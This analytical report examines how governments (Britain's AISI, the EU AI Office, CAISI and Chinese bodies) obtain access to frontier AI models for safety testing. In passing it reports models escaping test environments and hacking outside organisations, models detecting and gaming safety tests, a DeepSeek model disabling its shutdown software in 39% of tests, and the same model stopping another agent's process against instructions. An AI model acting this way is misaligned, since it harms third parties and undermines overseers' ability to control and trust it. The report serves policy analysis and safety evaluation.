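Other allied institutes have published much less about what companies gave them, and their agreements often concern testing methods. AISI's 2024 agreement with the United States included shared access to models, but AISI describes its May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute as covering best practice in evaluation and the sharing of research findings. Under that agreement, Australia could learn a good deal about how to test a model and what AISI had found without receiving a model.

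Singapore's August 2026 enclave trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a clear case of direct testing. But that model was already public, so for a company worried about leaks or a delayed launch, the trial was a much smaller concession than giving AISI access to Mythos 5 before release.

Japan's institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, when the company opened its Tokyo office. The memorandum covers evaluation methods but only states intent, so it is weaker evidence of openness than a completed test. The timing suggests a commercial motive, since a company entering a new market has reason to want good relations with the government.

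AISI announced a partnership with Canada's institute in May 2024. Jones reports that François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's finance minister, said Claude Mythos was serious enough to warrant the attention of all finance ministers. South Korea hosted the July 2026 meeting of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, where members continued work on common testing practices. None of this shows that a developer gave either country an unreleased model.

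The network's joint tests have let these countries work together while asking little of companies. The first exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released that July. The next compared results across languages using Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, whose weights were also public. AISI says the July 2025 exercise aimed to improve methods for testing AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

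Released models suit that purpose well. If institutes in Tokyo and Ottawa get different scores from the same model, they need to find out whether translation, software or marking caused the difference, which is easier when both can run the model freely. But such exercises provide little evidence of whether a company would trust all ten members with a model before launch.

Common methods could eventually help smaller institutes by making it easier for all ten members to trust one shared test. AISI would be an obvious candidate to run it, given its staff and its record with the companies. But its partners would then depend on AISI's access, so another American request like September's could cut off several allies at once.

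## The European Union's legal power to demand access

When Washington asked American companies to hold new models back from AISI, the institute had no legal power to demand access. The European Commission has that power under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission can order a developer to hand over documents and open a general-purpose model to testing, and can fine a company that refuses. The Act covers any developer that puts such a model on the European market, including American companies. Its rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

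### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's mildest power, under Article 91, is to request the technical documents that the Act makes developers keep and any other information it needs to check compliance (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, monitoring and external evaluation.

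Article 92 covers access to the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may test a model if the documents don't show whether its developer complies with the Act. It may also test one of the most capable models to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Its request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

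The law mentions access through an ordinary interface and to source code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may also include the weights, the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during a test. It may be as broad as the access the developer's own employees have. No foreign government evaluator is known to have had that much access to a leading American model.

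The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record its tests, as far as the confidentiality of the evaluation requires. This would let evaluators keep their questions secret. But a developer aware of the Mythos 5 incident at AISI will want to know what its model is doing during a test, and without logs it would have to rely on the Commission to tell it.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, either through an open call or directly from the Act's Scientific Panel of 60 specialists. It must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and whether they can keep secrets. A company may object to an expert but cannot veto one. The contract rule could count against private testers, who know the models best because they have worked for the companies that make them. Nationality may also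 be a problem, because showing source code to a Chinese member of the panel could count as a deemed export. The panel includes citizens of China, Britain and the United States, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and lists refusing access for an evaluation among the offences. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. It also gives a lower ceiling for refusing access, 1% or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no separate ceiling for that offence.

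A fine on that scale could change a company's decision. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. In the earlier invented example, European access brought the company $120 million but cost it $264 million once Washington objected, a net loss of $144 million. The threat of a fine would offset that loss if the company thought there was at least a 24% chance of paying the maximum.

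The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model or remove it from the market. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) reported his statement in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* after a run of incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

The AI Office's staffing is a weakness. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Meanwhile, the Commission can hire outside experts, but Christoph thinks few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models.

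### Models that are not yet on the market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, included on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Read literally, the definition prevents the AI Office from ordering Anthropic to open an unreleased Claude model, however dangerous. AISI's voluntary tests, by contrast, can cover unreleased models.

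The duty to evaluate a model before release falls on the developer and does not give the AI Office a right to take part, though some accounts suggest otherwise. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Virkkunen said in July, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, that advanced models must undergo evaluation before they reach the EU market.

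Two incidents from the summer have brought this power into dispute. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers replied that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Euronews also asks whether the law covers models that escape during tests, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

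The exemption seems hard to defend when a "research" model is breaking into other people's computers, but the law's wording supports the lawyers' reading. The Commission can partly get around this, because once a model is on sale, the AI Office can ask for any information it needs to check compliance. That could include what happened in earlier tests, but the office would learn of an escape only after it had happened.

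The implementing regulation gives the Commission some leverage before a model is released. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. A company close to a launch might offer early testing to avoid this. But the Commission would need evidence of an infringement, which is hard to gather about a model it hasn't seen.

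The law is also unclear about restricted releases. Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to American organisations, so it could argue that the model was never on the European market. The Commission could reply that the underlying model was on the market, because Fable 5.1 has the same weights and was on general sale. If so, the AI Office could demand a version without safeguards because Anthropic's own employees have one. Nobody has publicly tested either argument. In September the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

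### The Code of Practice

The Act says little about how a developer should evaluate a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators assess each model as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the external evaluation if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they looked early for evaluators and found nobody suitable.

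After release, signatories are also supposed to give some outside evaluators free access to a model's most capable version, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code protects evaluators' secrets by barring developers from training on the test questions and answers without permission. Developers send the AI Office a full report on a model's risks but can leave sensitive material out of any public summary. The Act separately binds the Commission and its experts to confidentiality.

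None of this requires a government evaluator. Anthropic could have METR do the testing, leave out both AISI and ENISA, and still comply with the Code.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that matters for outside testing. It said that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Meta refused to sign. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reports that Meta argued the rules stifle innovation. Meta also complained of legal uncertainty and of demands that go beyond the Act.

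Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not exempt it from the Act. According to Christoph, companies outside the Code should expect more requests for information under the Commission's guidelines, and should answer in greater detail. The AI Office can also demand access to a model whether or not its developer has signed.

### The negotiations over Mythos

The EU began seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos models months before it could compel any company to provide access. Talks started shortly after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, though neither side has published the date of the first request. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports four or five meetings by the end of May.

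| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic launches Mythos Preview, and talks begin soon afterwards |
| 6 May | The AI Office tells the European Parliament that it has no access |
| 28 May | Commission officials are due in San Francisco to ask for the model |
| 30–31 May | Anthropic offers ENISA access |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12–30 June | An American order bars foreigners from using it |
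| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

The early talks went badly. In May Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. That month George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission offering access to his company's new cyber model. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* presents the offer as OpenAI exploiting its competitor's difficulty, which seems right. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank were also pressing for access, because Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks use.

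Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported the planned trip to San Francisco on 28 May. Anthropic made its offer that weekend. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA could join Project Glasswing and would be the first EU agency to get the model.

The two sides then had to agree on terms. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that one issue was how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems when European bodies used the model. *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, by Pisonero Hernández, cites a source who said the EU needed a framework for "secure access". It was also unclear whether ENISA would pay the commercial rate like other Glasswing members. Such questions take lawyers and security staff time to settle, and some would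 have come up with any foreign agency.

The American order of 12 June then made the offer impossible to carry out. ENISA met Anthropic on 18 June as planned, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*, but the Commission now had to talk to the White House as well. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) includes ENISA among the organisations the order cut off. ENISA had probably joined the programme without receiving the model, since its spokesperson had said in early June that the conditions were still under discussion.

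The Commission confirmed that ENISA had access 72 days after Washington lifted the order on 30 June. The order was in force for 18 of the 102 days between the offer and that confirmation. Washington's slow approval of foreign partners may account for some of the remaining delay, but nobody has published enough to separate its effect from that of the negotiations over terms.

News reports put the delay at either three or five months because they counted from different events. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* counts from Anthropic's offer in late May. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) counts three months from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. The headline of BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives five months. That fits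 the period since April, when the talks concerned Mythos Preview, although the article itself dates the talks from June.

The shorter period is how long Anthropic took to deliver what it had promised, and the longer one is how long the EU waited for any Mythos model.

### ENISA's tests and their legal basis

The New Indian Express reported that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, when it received Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI had released Astra only a week earlier. The same law applied to both companies, so it can't explain why OpenAI provided its models so much faster. OpenAI had volunteered in May and wanted to look more helpful than its rival. The American order in June had also named Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's.

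Techzine reports that ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence. That suggests work such as finding weaknesses in European networks so that their owners can repair them. This differs from deciding whether Anthropic has made the model safe enough to sell, although ENISA will learn something about the model's hacking ability from using it.

BDM cites Article 55 of the Act as the legal basis for the tests. This is probably a mistake, because Article 55 sets out what developers of the most capable models must do and gives ENISA no right to test them. Article 92 gives the power to evaluate models to the AI Office and to experts the Commission appoints. The Commission has not announced any Article 92 evaluation of Mythos 5 or said that it appointed ENISA to carry one out. ENISA's access therefore seems to rest on its agreement with Anthropic.

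Article 92 of the Act gave European regulators the power, from 2 August, to make an American company share its best model, although The Next Web had claimed in June that the Act had no such mechanism. But the power exists to check compliance and investigate risks, and an agency that wants to use a model to protect hospitals or banks has no obvious right to it under that article. The EU probably had to negotiate for the defensive access it got, even after 2 August.

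### Whether the law produced the access

The Commission used its coming powers as a threat. In May, Regnier said that once the powers took effect, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen also said that access to models would become mandatory where necessary. ENISA got access 39 days after the powers took effect, which is at least consistent with the threat having worked.

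But Anthropic made its offer two months before the AI Office could compel anything. When access finally came, Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company. Officials tend to say such things regardless of what happened in private, so the early offer is better evidence than his statement.

The Commission's legal power did not automatically bring access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released the model on 1 September, when the Commission already had its full powers, but ENISA did not get it. If legal power had led Anthropic to share the earlier model with ENISA, one might have expected it to share the newer one too. The Commission may have decided not to ask, or may have doubted that the model was on the European market.

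The access most likely came from negotiation, helped by competition from OpenAI and pressure from European banks and ministers. The law made an outright refusal riskier, since Anthropic would need the AI Office's goodwill after August. The law will be tested more fairly when the Commission formally demands access to a model that a developer wants to withhold. The Commission had announced no such demand by early December 2026.

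### Comparison with the British route

| | Britain's AISI | EU |
|---|---|---|
| First known access to a Mythos model | April 2026 | by 10 September 2026 |
| Known depth | cyber safeguards removed | unspecified, for defensive use |
| Most it can legally demand | nothing | weights, source code, employee-level access |
| Mythos 5.1 before release | no | no |
| Mythos 5.2 | alignment tests | no reported access |

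Britain's voluntary route was faster and, as far as outsiders can tell, gave deeper access. AISI had an experienced team and working relationships with the companies before Mythos existed. It also can't fine anyone, and it helps developers fix the dangerous flaws they show it. A developer that shows the AI Office such a flaw may be handing evidence to its regulator, so the EU's powers could make companies more guarded in the voluntary dealings that ENISA depends on.

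The US government's June order stopped both routes, and The Next Web reported that Britain's request for an exemption had "zero chance" of success.

The EU's legal power would matter if Washington asked companies to keep a model from the AI Office. A company can quietly agree to delay a voluntary British test, but it could be fined for ignoring a formal European demand, so it would have to choose between obeying Washington and obeying the EU. The maximum fine in the earlier example is $600 million, close to the $540 million that an 18-day American ban would cost the same imaginary company.

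Washington can act faster than the Commission. Anthropic lost its models within hours of Lutnick's letter, whereas the Commission must give a company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The company could then challenge the fine in court. A developer facing conflicting demands from both would therefore probably obey Washington first, unless the Commission was ready to take the developer's models off the European market.

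Enforcement could also bring retaliation against Europe. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would face severe consequences. The Commission might hesitate to start another fight over model access that it can get by asking.

The EU is also trying to make access easier to request. The Commission and ENISA are drafting a blueprint for who should get advanced models and on what terms, and they plan to have a secure platform for testing the models' cyber abilities by the end of 2026. Anthropic and ENISA spent the summer arguing about such terms, so standard terms might save months next time.

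### European developers

Mistral, a French company, is the only serious frontier contender based in the EU. It has signed the whole Code, so it has promised independent outside evaluation for any model that falls under the safety chapter. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which mention evaluation by independent testers, companies' home governments and other bodies those governments consider appropriate. A foreign institute would therefore evaluate Mistral's models with the French government's approval.

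There is no public evidence that Mistral has given an unreleased model to an American, British or Chinese government evaluator, or that any of them asked for one. The lack of known access is therefore weak evidence that Mistral is unwilling to give it. The international network's exercise with Mistral Large isn't an exception, because that model's weights were already public.

Mistral's incentives differ from Anthropic's. The AI Office, which has the power to compel access, is Mistral's home regulator, so Mistral cannot cite its home government's objections to refuse the office. An American or British test might help Mistral win customers abroad, but a leak or a delayed launch would probably hurt it more than its larger American competitors.

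No European government appears to have said publicly whether it would let Mistral open an unreleased model to foreign officials. France could object under a 1968 law that forbids French companies from giving foreign authorities technical or commercial information if doing so would harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. France does not appear to have applied this law to an AI model.

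France would probably accept British testing, since both countries belong to the international network of evaluators, and would probably oppose a Chinese request for access to anything beyond a released product. Its response to an American request is harder to predict. During the June ban, French leaders called for faster state backing for Mistral, which was already working with the bank BNP Paribas on an alternative to Mythos. If the French government wants Mistral to reduce French dependence on Washington, it may not want American officials studying the company's next model. But saying so would be awkward while the Commission claims the right to inspect the weights of American models.

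## Chinese companies and outside evaluators

English-language company surveys, government test reports and news coverage record no case in which a Chinese developer gave a foreign evaluator an unreleased model. This holds for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance. A company might have announced such access only in Chinese or arranged it privately.

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so foreign evaluators rarely need permission to test them after release. Foreign governments therefore know a good deal about what these models can do, but they usually learn it only after the models are public.

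### What the companies have disclosed

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has said the most about outside testing, in three surveys by the Future of Life Institute. In July 2025 it ticked the box for independent testing before release, but explained only that it intended to share its model with certain organisations it preferred not to name. It said the longest test lasted more than three weeks, with the model's filters switched off. A foreign institute could have been among the testers, though none has said it was.

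Later that year Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to China's industry ministry, on "general safety issues" in its GLM-4.6 model. The deepest access it reported gave evaluators unlimited queries to a version with no safety training or filters. Z.ai was evidently willing to open a model quite far, but it named no evaluator outside the Chinese government.

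In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), Z.ai said it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before release. The survey's heading lists GLM-4.6 again, but other companies answered about newer models, so Z.ai may have meant a later one. Even if it meant GLM-4.6, both answers could be true, since "general safety issues" need not include building weapons or hacking.

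Z.ai also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, as Mistral did. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, but two years later Z.ai said in the survey that it had not done so.

DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the 2026 survey, and the index does not cover Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent or ByteDance. But BusinessWorld, citing unnamed sources, reports that DeepSeek shared its V4 model with Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers before release, giving them a head start of several weeks to adapt their software. DeepSeek did not give the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD early access, although it had worked closely with Nvidia before.

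The episode suggests that DeepSeek can arrange confidential early access when it sees a benefit, although the chipmakers were not testing V4 for safety. It also suggests that DeepSeek kept this access inside China at some disadvantage to itself, since many of its customers presumably use Nvidia chips.

### Testing without permission

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that developers around the world use Alibaba's Qwen models, and that even Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, now releases the weights of some flagship models. CAISI can download such models and run them on rented computers, as any company could.

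CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese models, the last of these together with Britain's AISI.

| Model | Published | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | behind the best American model on almost every benchmark, and much easier to jailbreak |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | December 2025 | a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | about eight months behind the American frontier |
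| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | probably the most capable open-weight model when released |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | well behind the best American models at hacking |

The first evaluation compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

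The comparison of jailbreaks may favor the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's service, so its test would have missed any extra filters in DeepSeek's own app. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are closed, so CAISI could reach them only through a hosted service, which may have had such filters. CAISI's figure is still a fair guide for anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights, because they also get the model without the company's filters.

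The V4 evaluation is easier to check. CAISI (2026) used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's scores to make sure it had set the model up correctly. It also committed to nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method that psychologists use to compare students who have taken an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

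P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates ability by finding the values that best fit all the results, then converts it to a scale where every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 or 13 times V4's, so V4 would have about a 7% chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

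DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 scored 96% or 97% on three public mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek may have trained V4 on material resembling the public tests, or it may be worse at long programming tasks. An evaluator with access to the training data could help settle this.

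Outside evaluators came closest to testing a Chinese model before its full release with Kimi K3. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights for download by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, so the two governments had results a few days before the weights were due. But the public could already use K3, and the assessment mentions no special access from Moonshot. The way K3 was hosted also limited the institutes to a few tests.

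One test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, whereas the best models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is a better guide to K3's ability. Still, the single success shows that K3 can sometimes break into a small,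 poorly defended network unaided.

Neither the companies nor the Chinese government appears to have published a detailed reply to CAISI's numbers. The Commerce Ministry did respond to the distillation allegations, but its response concerned how Chinese companies build their models.

### What tests after release miss

Alibaba has not released the weights of its largest Qwen models, the Max series, and ByteDance has not released those of its flagship Doubao models. Foreign institutes therefore cannot download these models and can only query them through an ordinary interface. This makes the Chinese models that most resemble the closed American ones the hardest for foreigners to test.

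Evaluators who rely on open weights can start testing a model only after its release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, a month after the release. CAISI judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that its safeguards let it help users write exploits. Z.ai could not act on these findings before launch or recall copies already downloaded. Because users can also get round an open-weight model's safeguards, as CAISI notes, a warning before release is more useful for these models than for closed ones.

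Downloading the weights does not get a foreign institute the company's internal documents either, and no Chinese developer is known to have shared any.

Some models now also recognise when they are being tested. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, put models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu into fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that their awareness of being tested had risen within a few months from almost nothing to near the American level. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on this measure and Claude 4.5 Opus nearly 80%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Open weights help here because an evaluator can look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test, whereas AISI would need Anthropic's permission to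 do the same with Claude.

### How much the companies publish

Because so little outside testing happens before release, the companies' own results matter more. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine are the seven companies named above, plus Baidu and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), 31 releases had a published safety result that could be matched to a specific model, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

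These figures measure publication, and the companies may have tested many of the models privately. Z.ai, for example, described its work with CAICT on GLM-4.6 in answer to a survey. The total of 857 must also include many small models and minor updates that nobody would expect to be dangerous. A comparison of only Chinese and American flagship models would be more informative.

The 2026 index found no mention of tests for autonomous AI research, scheming or manipulation in the documents for three Chinese flagship models: DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. All three companies received an F for risk assessment, as did the French company Mistral, which suggests that the weakness is not limited to Chinese companies. The reviewers gave Alibaba some credit for disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

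Chinese companies also disclose little about the safety of their agents, the products that let a model act on a user's behalf. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only one of the five Chinese agents studied had any published safety framework or compliance standard. Five is a small sample, but the result is consistent with SemiAnalysis's.

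### Testing inside China

Chinese developers face a compulsory check before launch. Since August 2023, rules have required any company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard for the assessment calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

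The United States has no equivalent requirement, so in this respect the Chinese state has more control over its developers. But the review mostly covers what a chatbot tells the public, including politically forbidden content. A model could pass it by declining to discuss sensitive history and still be able to break into a company network. Registration is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tested for the dangers that concern AISI and CAISI.

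ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a CAICT testing programme that companies register for and that an industry alliance encourages them to join. In July 2025 CAICT published ratings of 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It judged one model's risk controllable, three low and nine medium, and the other two presumably rated worse. Most of its reported results are anonymous, which may persuade companies to take part but prevents customers from telling which company's model to avoid.

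The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, publishes more. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, the laboratory's assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models runs to roughly 100 pages and reaches conclusions much like those of Western laboratories. The laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that publishes risk scores for Chinese and foreign models, have also written a framework for managing frontier risks. Both have tested released models, but neither is known to receive unreleased ones from other developers.

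The China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represents China in international discussions, though its name makes it sound like the country's counterpart to AISI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. A foreign institute seeking a Chinese testing partner would probably have more success with CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory.

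In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a private Chinese group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published an unusually frank assessment of a domestic model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017. The group ran 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that the model behaved better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including one on blackmail.

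But when the model saw a warning that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2%, which suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and had no settled aim of staying on. This is somewhat reassuring, but the lower rate depends on users including the instruction. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

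Fangcun had no early access, money or free computing from DeepSeek. It used the public interface between 4 and 25 October. The model came out on 17 October, so Fangcun presumably tested older versions before then. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. A Chinese tester was in much the same position as a foreign one, and early access seems to depend at least as much on official standing as on nationality.

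### Chinese legal limits

A Chinese company that wanted to admit a foreign evaluator would have to consider several laws that were not written for model testing. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. The fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases, and the authorities can suspend the business.

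AISI probably isn't a law-enforcement body, since it has no power to punish anyone. The EU's AI Office is harder to classify because it can fine companies. If it formally demanded DeepSeek's internal test records, DeepSeek might need Beijing's approval to comply with European law. The Chinese law that could require this approval also lets the government restrict exports of "important data", a category that officials define sector by sector.

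China's state-secrets law, revised in 2024, covers scientific and technical matters that affect national security. Most of a commercial chatbot's training data would not qualify as secret, but records of work for the military or the police might. American officials have alleged that Alibaba and Z.ai have military ties, which both companies deny. If the allegations are true, the companies would have an additional legal reason to withhold documents from foreigners.

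China also keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export without a licence. In 2020 it added some AI technologies, including speech recognition and systems that recommend content to individual users. The Export Control Law of the same year treats handing a controlled item to a foreign person as an export, much as the American rule on deemed exports does. Showing restricted source code to a foreign evaluator in Beijing might therefore count as an export.

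DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have repeatedly published model weights, so these laws evidently do not prevent it. It is hard to see why a model that is safe to release worldwide would be too sensitive to show a British institute a month earlier. The laws are a greater obstacle to sharing training code, internal documents and closed flagship models. For open-weight models, official disapproval probably matters more than the text of the law.

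The Chinese government has shown it is prepared to use its discretion. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with technology export and foreign investment rules. News reports in 2025 had described travel restrictions on some DeepSeek employees. Neither case involved an evaluator, but a Chinese company aware of them would want official approval before sending engineers or an unreleased model to London.

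A company about to publish its weights would lose little from a leak except its head start. Its situation is therefore similar to the earlier hypothetical in which a rival state's evaluator could not leak anything, but the expected penalty at home was still enough to rule out access.

### The Chinese case for caution

Chinese critics think American security tests are part of an effort to hold their country back. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), published in September, is a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The translation's preface says the "security threats" in the report ultimately serve to lobby the American state to suppress China. It argues that the United States built its dominance on systems the whole world uses, such as payments, satellite positioning and operating systems, and can turn them into weapons, as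 when it restricted Russia's use of American software. It attributes the American alarm to the threat that cheap Chinese models pose to this dominance.

These critics can cite the American government's own words and actions. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The Commerce Department had put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its trade blacklist in January 2025. A Z.ai executive who gave CAISI an unreleased model would be helping the same department that restricts the company's purchases of American technology.

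American proposals often link testing to restrictions. The CNAS report recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and that allies act together against the spread of Chinese AI. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, opposes a ban on Chinese models but pairs testing with restrictions. If test results lead to penalties, early access would give Washington several extra weeks to prepare those penalties.

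Chinese companies also cannot do well on every part of the American tests. CAISI found, for example, that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so Moonshot would risk trouble with its own regulator if it trained the model to satisfy CAISI on this point.

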